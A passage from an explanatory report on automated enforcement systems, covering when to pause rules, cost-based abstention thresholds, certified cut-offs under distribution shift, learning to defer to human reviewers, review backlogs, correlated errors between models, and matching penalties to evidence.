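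A new rule can have a much lower cap, since the operator has no normal volume to maintain. HMRC's relaunched Child Benefit scheme started with 50 new cases a week, few enough for a separate team to check every one. Setting the cap at the number of cases people can review lets the operator measure the error rate before deciding to raise the cap.

### The harm let through while a breaker is open

Stopping an enforcement rule spares the innocent people it would have penalised and lets through the violators it would have caught. The cost rule for choosing a threshold also applies to this decision, but with the precision of all the enforcement rule's penalties in place of the probability that a single case is a violation.

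If a wrongful penalty is as bad as a missed violation, the operator should stop the rule when precision falls below 50%. The example platform's precision after the change in habits is about 48%, so stopping the rule would be barely worthwhile, sparing 99,000 innocent accounts but letting through 90,000 violators. If a wrongful penalty is nine times as bad, the limit is 90% and stopping is clearly right. During the spam attack, with precision at 95%, stopping would do more harm than good under either assumption.

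Pausing automated enforcement does less harm if other safeguards catch the violations later. Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot, ClueBot NG, broke down four times in early 2011, for days or weeks at a stretch, and *When the Levee Breaks* (2013) measured the effect. Bad edits took almost twice as long to undo, and a smaller share of the edits made during the outages was undone while the bot was off. Readers saw more vandalism for longer, but people and other tools eventually undid most of it.

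Wikipedia could accept this because it keeps every earlier version of a page and has many volunteers looking for vandalism. A bank that stops blocking suspicious payments may never get the money back, and a platform can't undo the spread of a hostage video. In cases like these, violations missed during even a short halt can do lasting harm, so the operator needs a milder measure to take over when the breaker trips, such as delaying a payment for a few hours.

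When a change to the rule trips the breaker, the operator may be able to keep enforcing with the previous version. Google returned to its previous list, which still warned people about dangerous sites. This is a good reason to keep the last working version of every rule ready to run. Reverting won't help when the trip was caused by a change in the world, because the previous version was set on the same outdated cases.

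## When the system should abstain from deciding

A system that abstains acts on clear cases and passes only doubtful ones to a human reviewer or a second model. This is more selective than a circuit breaker, which stops all of a rule's penalties, including the correct ones. Abstention works as long as the system can identify doubtful cases, and it may lose that ability when conditions change.

### Penalise, release or refer

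The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The system calculates the expected cost of each possible action and takes the cheapest. Suppose a wrongful penalty costs 20, a missed violation costs 5, and a review costs 1 and always reaches the right answer. For a case with probability $p$ of being a violation, the expected costs are

$$\text{penalise: } 20(1-p) \qquad \text{release: } 5p \qquad \text{refer: } 1$$

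The system should refer cases when $p$ is between 0.20 and 0.95. Above 0.95, penalising has a lower expected loss than referring, because $20(1-p) < 1$. Below 0.20, releasing does, because $5p < 1$. If nobody could review cases, the system would have to penalise from 0.80 upwards, according to the formula for a single threshold. At exactly 0.80, penalising and releasing each have an expected loss of 4, so a review reduces the expected loss by 3.

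The band of cases referred for review narrows as reviews cost more. Its lower cut-off is the ratio of the review cost to the cost of a missed violation, and its upper cut-off is 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the cost of a wrongful penalty. At a review cost of 4, the two cut-offs meet and no cases are referred.

Reviewers' mistakes also narrow the range in which the system should abstain. If reviewers get 10% of innocent cases and 10% of violations wrong, a referral costs $1 + 0.1 \times 20(1-p) + 0.1 \times 5p$, or $3 - 1.5p$, where $p$ is the probability of a violation. Comparing this with the costs of enforcing and not enforcing gives the new cut-offs.

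| Review | Release below | Penalise above |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, no mistakes | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Costs 2, no mistakes | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Costs 4, no mistakes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Costs 1, 10% wrong | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Costs 1, 20% wrong | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Mistakes raise the lower cut-off most, because every probably innocent person whom the system refers is somebody a reviewer might wrongly penalise.

Tortorella derived the two cut-offs for unequal penalties and tested them on diabetes diagnoses (*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, 2000). Referral was worthwhile under only three of the seven sets of penalties he tried. When the penalties for errors were 16 and 32 times the penalty for a referral, the rule referred 70% of the patients with diabetes and 57% of those without. A platform that referred so many cases would save little work.

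The system only has to determine which side of each cut-off $p$ falls on, not its exact value (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). But Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the estimated probabilities are wrong, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a constant bias moves the effective cut-off by the same amount. If scores are five points too high, a case scored 0.95 really has a 0.90 chance of being a violation. Penalising it has an expected loss of 2, twice that of a review.

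A change in the base rate can do more damage. When violators fall from 1% to 0.1% of the example platform's accounts and nothing else changes, an account with an old score of 0.95 has only about a 0.65 probability of being a violator. The correct band on the old scores now runs from 0.72 to 0.995. An operator that keeps the old cut-offs would automatically penalise people who have about a one-in-three chance of being innocent.

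### Trading coverage for fewer errors

Many operators can't estimate what a review costs. Selective classification doesn't need that estimate. It uses coverage (the share of cases the system decides itself) and the error rate among those cases. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong. If it instead refers the 300 cases with the lowest confidence for review, and those include 60 of the mistakes, it decides 700 cases and gets 20 wrong. Coverage falls from 100% to 70%, and the error rate from 8% to about 3%.

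The operator can then fix one quantity and optimise the other. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) studies the version that maximises coverage within an error limit. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) instead caps the share of referrals, which suits an operator limited by how fast reviewers can work. But a fixed cap is risky during a shift. If the number of doubtful cases doubles, the system has to decide many of them itself when it is least reliable.

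In enforcement, the error limit should apply only to penalties. The example platform would meet a 1% error limit across all decisions without referring anyone, even though one in ten of its penalties is wrongful.

### Cut-offs with a guarantee

A cut-off may meet the limit on past cases by luck. Conformal and related methods account for this by setting the cut-off on labelled cases held out from training, and they give a mathematical guarantee about future errors.

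*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Learn-then-Test. It starts with a very strict cut-off, counts the mistakes among the held-out cases that the system would decide at that cut-off, and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the error limit, the method tries a slightly looser cut-off. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last cut-off that passed. If none passes, the system abstains on everything.

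Certifying a strict error limit takes many labelled cases. To show with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, the operator needs at least 22 cases without a mistake. A 5% limit requires 45 and a 1% limit requires 230, and any mistakes raise these numbers. The calculation is the one behind the rule of three, which uses 95% confidence.

Conformal prediction measures how poorly the correct label fits the model's output in each held-out case, then sets a cutoff that 90% of those cases stay within. For a new case, it lists every label within that cutoff. The list will include the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. The system acts if the list contains exactly one label and abstains otherwise.

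Even if at most 10% of the lists omit the correct label, more than 10% of the system's decisions can be wrong. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 lists contain both "violation" and "innocent", so the system abstains on those cases. Those lists can't be wrong, so all 100 permitted mistakes could fall among the 500 cases the system decides, and 20% of its decisions would be wrong.

Both methods assume that new cases and held-out cases are drawn at random from the same pool. That assumption fails when innocent people on the example platform change their habits, and more than half of the platform's penalties are then wrongful. A cut-off certified on last year's accounts would still be certified, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the problem.

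### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar cases

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. One is ambiguity, where the model has seen similar cases but can't reliably tell which label is right. A joke that reads like a threat might score 0.6, which would put it in the referral band. The other is novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. A novel case can score 0.99 because many classifiers grow more confident with distance from the boundary they learned between violators and innocent people, and a new kind of innocent behaviour may lie far onto the violators' side.

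Raising the confidence threshold won't make a system safe if its most confident decisions are often wrong. Saeed and colleagues tested a small language model on sorting bank customers' questions and financial tweets, neither of which it had trained on. Of the 5% of decisions in which it was most confident, 30% to 60% were wrong.

One way to adapt a cut-off to a shift is to reweight the held-out cases, giving more influence to those that resemble current ones. Suppose 90% of the held-out cases are established users, on whom the system errs 2% of the time, and 10% are newcomers, on whom it errs 10% of the time. The overall error rate is 2.8%. If newcomers now make up half of all cases, the reweighted estimate is 6%, and the operator can tighten the cut-off. The operator must know how the mix has changed and have enough held-out cases of each kind. Reweighting can't help when the same behaviour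 now means something different.

Online adjustment changes the cut-off as outcomes arrive. To keep wrongful penalties to 10% of the total, the operator could raise the cut-off by nine small steps after each wrongful penalty and lower it by one after each correct penalty. The steps cancel out when one penalty in ten is wrongful, and the cut-off rises when mistakes are more common. The operator doesn't have to know what kind of shift has occurred, but does need to find out promptly whether each penalty was correct, which often isn't possible. The method also controls only the long-run average, so many people can still be wrongly penalized in a bad week.

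A separate filter for unfamiliar inputs compares each new case with the training data and refers it for review if the difference is too great, whatever its score. Hendrickx and colleagues note that an operator can add one to any existing model. But the filter doesn't use the model's output, so it can't learn where the model tends to go wrong, and it depends on a good measure of similarity. It may refer honest newcomers who look unfamiliar but are easy to judge, and it will pass a familiar video that people now share for a different reason.

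### Certified abstention in nine shifted settings

Saeed and colleagues tested how well certified cut-offs work after a shift. They used two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to pick one answer from a list. After training and certifying the models on four familiar tasks, they tested them in nine altered settings. Some had new subject matter, such as the banking questions. Others changed how common each answer was, included requests that fitted none of the specific answers, or reordered and reworded the options. They trained each model three times, which gave 27 tests per model. A test counts as a violation if more than 10% of the system's answers were wrong, excluding cases where it abstained.

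The ordinary cut-off came from the familiar tasks. The stricter cut-off, which applied to every case, also had to pass on two further tasks that stood in for a distribution shift. The table also includes two simpler methods, one that certifies a cut-off on the model's highest probability and another that uses conformal lists.

| Method | Violations, smaller model | Coverage | Violations, larger model | Coverage |
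|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cut-off | 4 of 27 | 33.3% | 6 of 27 | 60.1% |
| Stricter cut-off | 3 of 27 | 32.8% | 2 of 27 | 52.7% |
| Highest probability | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| Conformal lists | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% |

Certification allows a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. If that had held in the new settings, we would expect at most 2.7 violations in 27 tests. The ordinary cut-off exceeded this number with both models, while the stricter one came close to it with the smaller model and stayed under it with the larger. Saeed and colleagues make clear that the guarantee never covered unfamiliar settings. The 27 tests share questions, so they are not independent, and five of the larger model's six violations came from a single training run. Saeed and colleagues identified the stricter cut-off's advantage only after seeing the results, and they say it needs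 confirmation.

A low violation count can also mean that the system hardly answered anything. With a 5% limit, the ordinary cut-off produced no violations, but coverage was 0.0% for the smaller model and 1.4% for the larger. Reporting only the error rate would make this look like a success.

The ordinary version used a separate test for unfamiliar inputs and applied the stricter cut-off only to cases unlike earlier ones. This did not change the number of violations at the 10% limit. Applying the stricter cut-off to every case reduced violations, particularly for the larger model, so many of that model's avoidable mistakes must have been in cases the test had classed as familiar.

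The system also failed to abstain reliably when no right answer was available. Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from some questions, and the system still answered about 60% of them. An enforcement system that can choose only between "violation" and "innocent" may face a similar problem with a hacked account, where the posts break the rules but the owner has done nothing wrong.

### Letting a language model decide when to escalate

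An operator that uses a language model for enforcement could ask the model whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models this way on records of real decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic Wikipedia comments and film preferences. Each model received a case and a hint about how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

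DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each of eight models would escalate half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so by this estimate those two would escalate most cases even if they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. All eight models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so these figures may not apply to current systems, but an operator can't assume that a new model will escalate at the same point as its predecessor.

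The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. Without the hint, they escalated as if they were between 76% and 97% accurate on average, when the true averages were 75% to 80%. They were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. Averages hid some of the worst errors. GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and a true one of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

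The next experiment assumed that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, so a model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. These are the shares of correct choices between acting and escalating:

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

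Training worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the hint, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on film preferences, which the training examples did not cover.

Without the hint, though, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when a wrong action counted as four times as bad as an escalation. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but with a made-up accuracy figure, usually 75% to 85%. Training had taught it to apply the rule for weighing wrong actions against escalations, but not to recognise when it was likely to be wrong. In a real system, the hint would come from past cases, so it could be badly out of date after a shift, and a model trained like this would probably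 follow it anyway.

### A sepsis model that can answer "indeterminate"

The Epic Sepsis Model produced so many alerts when COVID-19 arrived that one hospital paused it. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that first checks whether a patient is similar enough to its reference cases to assess. It condenses the patient's record into a short list of numbers and compares this with those cases, which come from patients with sepsis and patients without. If at most 5% of the cases in each group are as unusual as the new patient, the model returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score.

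Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on past records of 515,720 patients from two US health systems. COMPOSER marked about 20% of hourly assessments as indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. In intensive care at the health system that had supplied no training data, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, 85% fewer than the 0.296 raised by an ordinary neural network.

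That comparison is weaker evidence for abstention than it looks, because COMPOSER also processes old and missing measurements differently, which may explain part of the improvement. The reported precision was also almost the same for both models, at 24.3% and 23.0%, although removing 85% of the false alarms while keeping the correct ones would have roughly tripled it.

COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments in San Diego in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the launch with 1,152 from the following five months. After the launch, 9.5% of patients died in hospital. A statistical forecast based on earlier trends had predicted 11.4%, so the difference would mean 22 lives saved. The share of patients who received the full recommended treatment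 was 53.4%, against a forecast of 48.4%.

The study wasn't randomised, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites. Much of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast, since the actual death rate before the launch was 10.3%. Boussina and colleagues don't report how many patients COMPOSER marked as indeterminate or what happened to those patients, and they didn't study how alerts affected patients without sepsis. The results support using the alert system as a whole, but we can't tell from them whether abstention saved any lives.

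*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of COMPOSER in which a language model reads the doctors' notes in uncertain cases, where the score is between 0.5 and 0.75. Higher scores trigger an alert directly. In six weeks of live use with 754 patients, 58.2% of alerts were correct, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and both versions caught 70.8% of sepsis cases. The improvement came from the extra information in the notes. The language model would not catch an unfamiliar patient who wrongly scored 0.9, because it only checks scores between 0.5 and 0.75.

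Staff also need clear instructions for handling an indeterminate result. Without them, they will probably treat the patient as low-risk, because a patient without a risk score triggers no alert. The COMPOSER developers acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat indeterminate patients differently from low-risk ones. They suggest separating the reasons for abstaining, so that missing data could prompt a doctor to order more tests.

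### Who gets referred

Abstention can raise a system's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets in which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. In a set of online comments, for example, models linked mentions of Christianity with whether a comment was toxic. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On celebrity photographs, where models used gender as a shortcut for identifying hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group fell. On the comments and two other datasets, accuracy for that group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

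Even when every group benefited from abstention, the gains were unequal. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, letting the model abstain on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst.

Abstaining when confidence is low can raise a model's error rate for some groups, because a misleading shortcut makes the model confident as well as wrong. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 60 of 100 harmless comments in a dialect, 50 of them with high confidence, and correctly clears the other 40, 10 of them with high confidence. If it abstains whenever its confidence is low, it decides 60 comments and gets 50 wrong, so its error rate for that dialect rises from 60% to 83%.

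Jones and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training models to do well on the group where they performed worst. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires a group label for each training case, and many platforms don't have that information or may not want to collect it.

More recent studies cited by Saeed and colleagues find that an error limit can hold for a whole population but fail within particular groups. Certifying a separate cut-off for each group would address this, but it would require labelled cases from every group. HMRC's Child Benefit pilot had enough labelled cases for a basic check in Northern Ireland, where so many flagged families were still eligible that no reasonable error limit would have allowed automatic suspensions.

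Referral can burden a person even if the reviewer decides correctly. Jones and colleagues leave the burdens of abstention and of unequal coverage between groups to future work. On Xiaohongshu, an account stays restricted if the second model's prediction is uncertain. If the model performs poorly on one dialect, innocent people who write in it could stay restricted longer than everyone else.

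## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers or a second model

Abstention is useful only if a reviewer or another system can decide the cases that the first system leaves undecided. A distribution shift produces more doubtful cases while the number of reviewers stays the same, so review is slowest when the operator most needs it.

### How a four-day surge takes 24 days to clear

Suppose an operator's reviewers can decide 20,000 cases a day and normally receive 15,000. Then people's habits change, and for four days the system refers 45,000 cases a day. The queue grows by 25,000 a day and reaches 100,000. When referrals fall back to 15,000, the reviewers can clear only 5,000 old cases a day, so emptying the queue takes another 20 days.

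If reviewers take the oldest cases first, someone referred at the peak waits five days, and the average wait over the whole 24 days is two and a half. These figures depend heavily on the daily number at which referrals settle. At 18,000 a day the backlog would take 50 days to clear, and at 20,000 it would never clear. Hiring is too slow to help, because expert reviewers train for about two months before they work at full standard, according to PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos*.

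Most systems refer posts in the same range of scores however long the review queue is, which is part of the problem. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a rule that takes the queue into account. For each type of post, the software estimates the harm of deciding without a review. It refers a post only if that harm outweighs the delay to other posts, which it judges by how many similar posts are already waiting. In simulations, this rule did much better than rules that ignored the queue.

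The rule has a drawback during a shift, because a longer queue makes the system decide more cases itself just when its estimates of harm are out of date. Lykouris and Weng partly address this with a version that prioritizes types of post on which it has little data, so that it keeps learning. They assume that reviewers always decide correctly.

### What to do with the cases that are waiting

The operator has to decide how to treat people until a reviewer reaches their cases. Suppose 100,000 cases are waiting, of which 30,000 are violations and 70,000 are not.

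| Choice | Innocent users | Victims of real violations |
|---|---|---|
| Release until reviewed | No penalty | No protection for up to five days |
| Hold with a light restriction | Limited use for up to five days | Partial protection |
| Penalise by default | Full penalty until a review or successful appeal | Full protection |
| Review the most harmful first | Low-ranked cases may wait up to 24 days | Quickest help in the worst cases |

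Holding a case is better than releasing it if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm to innocent users. If 30% of cases are violations, a day of an unchecked violation must be more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as bad as a day of restriction for an innocent person. Delaying a large payment to a new recipient could easily meet that test. Stopping someone's benefits is much harder to justify, because the hold is a severe penalty for a person with no other income. When Bank of America abandoned individual investigations, it in effect penalised people by default.

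Ranking by harm settles only the order of review, so an operator has to combine it with one of the other choices. It could hold the cases that threaten serious harm and release the rest. The ranking shouldn't follow the score alone, because review is least likely to change the decision in the highest-scoring cases, at least while the scores are sound. The ranking should also count the harm an innocent person suffers by staying restricted, which is greater for a shopkeeper with a frozen account than for someone who can't post a comment.

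### Learning which cases a reviewer handles better

In ordinary abstention, a system refers a case because the model is unsure, whether or not the reviewer is likely to do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes "learning to defer", in which the system also accounts for the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should normally pass such cases to a doctor, but should decide them itself if the doctor is even worse at them. Ordinary abstention is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer is equally reliable on all inputs.

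Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train such a system. It should defer if the reviewer's chance of being right about a case is at least as high as the model's. To learn this, the model gets a third possible answer, "defer", alongside "violation" and "innocent". If $y$ is the true answer to a past case and $m$ is what the reviewer said, training minimises

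$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

where each $q$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always rewards the true answer, and rewards "defer" only on cases that the reviewer got right. Let $\eta$ be the chance that a case is a violation and $e$ the reviewer's chance of being right about it. The formula is smallest when the three answers get probabilities of

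$$\frac{\eta}{1+e}, \qquad \frac{1-\eta}{1+e}, \qquad \frac{e}{1+e}$$

Since the denominators are equal, "defer" scores highest when $e$ is larger than both $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. If the model is 70% sure that a post in some dialect is harmless, and a reviewer who doesn't speak the dialect is right about such posts 60% of the time, the model should decide.

A simpler method is to train one model on the task and another to predict the reviewer's accuracy, then send a case to the reviewer when the second model is more confident than the first. Mozannar and Sontag found that this wastes some of the first model's training on cases that the reviewer will handle anyway. In a test with 2,000 training images and a simulated reviewer who knew five of the ten kinds of object, joint training gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the simpler method.

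Letting either the model or the reviewer decide a case, depending on which is more confident, can also be unfair. In a test on tweets, the model's false-positive rate was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap for a simulated reviewer was only 3 points. When the more confident of the two decided, the gap rose to 45 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not significantly reduce it. Because adding a reviewer with a small gap can make the combined system less fair than the model alone, an operator has to measure the combined system's errors.

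### Fraud analysts with limited time

These methods would send every case to the best reviewer, who would soon be overloaded. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on each person's workload. The experiments used a public dataset of a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones; 1.1% of the artificial applications were fraudulent. One model raised alerts, and nine simulated analysts with different weaknesses reviewed them. Only one analyst had seen each past alert, as in most real offices.

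Their method estimates how likely the model and each analyst are to be right about each new alert. A solver then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, aiming for as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding anyone's capacity. In tests, the method reduced the average cost of errors by 8.4%. It beat an earlier method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, that comparison was inconclusive, and the method did no better than assigning alerts at random.

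The operator enters reviewers' capacities only when it assigns the cases, so it can adjust for absences without retraining. Alves and colleagues also train the fraud model on all alerts, including those it will probably pass to reviewers. A model trained only on the cases it is expected to keep will do worst on the others, which it will have to decide when staff are away.

Assigning cases by predicting each reviewer's mistakes doesn't always work better than assigning them at random. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulated 50 analysts in 300 scenarios, some with half the team absent. For the full mixed team, random assignment produced a weighted error count of about 755, compared with about 780 for two methods that predicted each analyst's mistakes and 918 for the model alone. The prediction methods probably did worse than random assignment because the past cases included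 too few frauds to show which analysts were good at spotting them. This problem is common in enforcement, and a new kind of fraud makes it worse because no reviewer has a record on it yet.

Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. An operator that has reviewers work overtime to clear a backlog may therefore wrongly penalise more people.

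Mou and colleagues' system learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes and tracks their recent results. In a hate-speech test with a simulated reviewer who steadily got worse, it raised overall accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1%. But it gets results only for the cases it refers, so it has to keep referring a few to a tired reviewer to detect when that person has recovered. Mou and colleagues also assume that the cases don't change, so their results don't show how the system would perform under distribution shift.

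### Making human review more than a formality

Reviewers often disagree. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. A single review is therefore weak evidence in a borderline case.

Reviewers can agree with one another and still be wrong. Tech Policy Press' *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* describes annotators who noticed new words that dehumanised certain groups but were missing from a codebook based on X's policy. Reviewers who followed that codebook would agree with one another and miss the same posts. The article also warns that majority voting can reflect the existing hierarchy. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* says the company periodically checks that reviewers apply its policies consistently, but a team could be consistent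 by approving every flag, including the mistaken ones.

Reviewers who rely too heavily on the software's score can make worse decisions. In the *FiFAR* simulations, with alerts assigned at random, a team heavily swayed by the score had a weighted error count of about 814, compared with 738 for a standard team. Because the researchers built this deference into the simulated analysts, the result shows how much harm it might do but not how common it is. Real cases suggest it can be a serious problem, as when HMRC's staff let nearly every Child Benefit match through.

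Reviewers are more tempted to defer to the flag when they are short of time. If 100 reviewers share the 20,000 daily cases in the earlier example and each works seven hours, they have about two minutes per case. If the operator made the same reviewers handle all 45,000 cases during the surge, they would have 56 seconds per case. The operator's reports would no longer show a queue, but reviewers would probably just repeat the flag in many of their decisions.

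The best protection is evidence the first system didn't use, such as the employment records that HMRC checked too late. Reviewers also need the power to overturn a penalty, and the software has to carry out their decision, which Discord's software failed to do.

Operators should also measure how often reviewers disagree with the flags. On the example platform, a reviewer who approves every flag is right 90% of the time and looks almost as good as a careful one. After innocent people change their habits, the careful reviewer will reject about half the flags, while the other will still approve all of them. An operator can tell the two apart earlier by mixing in cases it knows to be innocent and showing the flag on a random half of them. If a reviewer clears 95% of the unflagged cases but only 60% of the flagged ones, the flag is influencing the reviewer's decisions.

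### Xiaohongshu's second model

A second model can review far more cases than people can. Wu and colleagues describe a language model at Xiaohongshu that re-examines accounts restricted by an older model. It has separate cut-offs for "risky" and "benign" verdicts, each based on the scores for that verdict.

The system responds more harshly, without human review, to accounts that score above the 99th percentile of risky scores. This happens to about 10% of all flagged accounts. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because only about 1% of accounts would be above the cut-off if both figures described the same group. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

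The system accepts a precision of 85–90% when identifying benign accounts. In the main test, the model could identify 54.5% of benign accounts at 90% precision but only 20.1% at 95%, so a stricter cut-off would leave many more innocent people restricted. At the accepted precision, at least one in ten released accounts isn't benign. Requiring more certainty to punish than to release makes sense if wrongful penalties are the worse mistake.

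This check releases only about 20% of the accounts that the older model wrongly restricted. The second model did much better when Xiaohongshu used it for account freezes, reducing wrongful penalties by about 70%.

The system never acts on a "borderline" verdict, because no cut-off would make such verdicts reliable. At 95% precision, the best of nine models identified only 19.2% of borderline accounts, and two identified none. Wu and colleagues explain that borderline accounts are undecided cases, so their scores tend to fall in the middle. An undecided case still means a restriction for the user.

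The main test used the live system's own decisions as the correct answers, and people rechecked a random share of them. If the live system routinely misjudged some group, the new model could score well by making the same mistake. The randomised comparison of account freezes is better evidence because it measured what released users did afterwards.

### When both models make the same mistake

A second model is most useful if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. When innocent people change their habits on the example platform, the first model wrongly flags 99,000 accounts. If the second model's errors are unrelated and it wrongly confirms 5% of those flags, 4,950 innocent people are penalised. If it also tends to flag the new behaviour and confirms 80%, 79,200 are penalised. These two possible second models could have performed equally well in tests before the shift.

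Two models trained on the same platform's past cases are likely to make the same mistakes on new behaviour, because those cases don't include it. Buying models from different companies may not prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to make the same mistakes. The overlap is greater between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. So Meta's claim that its AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff doesn't show that one of its models would catch another's.

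The second model should judge the case before it sees the first one's verdict. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model is more likely to adopt another system's wrong answer when the answer resembles a mistake the model itself tends to make.

Making the two checks work differently somewhat reduces the errors they share. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this on formal descriptions of what a program should do. When two descriptions in the same formal language were both wrong, they contained the same mistake 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. With two different languages, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. Enforcement is a different task, but this suggests changing the form of a check will remove only some shared errors. Using a different source of evidence may well remove more of them.

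An operator can measure the overlap by auditing a random sample of the first model's flags and counting how many of its mistakes the second model confirms. The operator has to repeat the audit after conditions change. If people reviewed only the cases on which the models disagree, they would miss the mistakes both models make, so some of the 20,000 daily reviews should go to a random sample of cases on which the models agree, even when there is a backlog.

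## Reversible penalties, notice, appeal and the law

The harm of a wrongful penalty is roughly its severity multiplied by how long it lasts. While a case waits for review, an innocent person may be unable to post for an hour or to pay the rent for a month. An operator can reduce this harm by making penalties milder or shorter, without making its scores more accurate. The operator can also act on weaker evidence when a penalty is mild and short than when it is permanent.

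### Matching the penalty to the evidence

Suppose a violator does 100 units of harm if left alone, and a wrongly banned user takes 100 days to rebuild elsewhere. The platform can hold the account's riskiest functions for two days while the user supplies proof, suspend the account until an appeal succeeds after nine days, or ban the user for good. Under the rule for choosing a threshold, a penalty that does $C$ units of harm to an innocent user and prevents $B$ units of harm by a violator is better than doing nothing when the probability of a violation is at least $C/(C+B)$.

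| Penalty | Harm per day | Days | $C$ | $B$ | Better than nothing from | Better than the next milder penalty from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 5 | 2 | 10 | 60 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Suspension | 10 | 9 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Ban | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

A suspension harms an innocent user by 80 units more than a hold does, but prevents only 30 more units of harm by a violator. The platform should therefore choose suspension over a hold only when the probability that the user is a violator is at least 80/110, or about 0.73. If it compared suspension only with doing nothing, it would start suspending users at 0.50, although a hold would be better for users between 0.50 and 0.73.

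The low threshold for a hold depends on reviewers keeping up. If a surge lengthens the wait from two days to ten, a hold does 50 units of harm to an innocent user, and the threshold for a worthwhile hold rises to about 0.45.

A lower threshold also affects more people. Wrongly suspending 0.1% of the example platform's innocent accounts would do 891,000 units of harm to 9,900 people. Wrongly holding 1% of them would do 990,000 units of harm to 99,000 people. The hold, though milder, would do slightly more harm in total, so it would be worth using only if it stopped enough extra violators.

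Multiplying severity by time probably understates the harm of long penalties. A second month without income is usually worse than the first because savings have run out, and back pay doesn't reverse an eviction.

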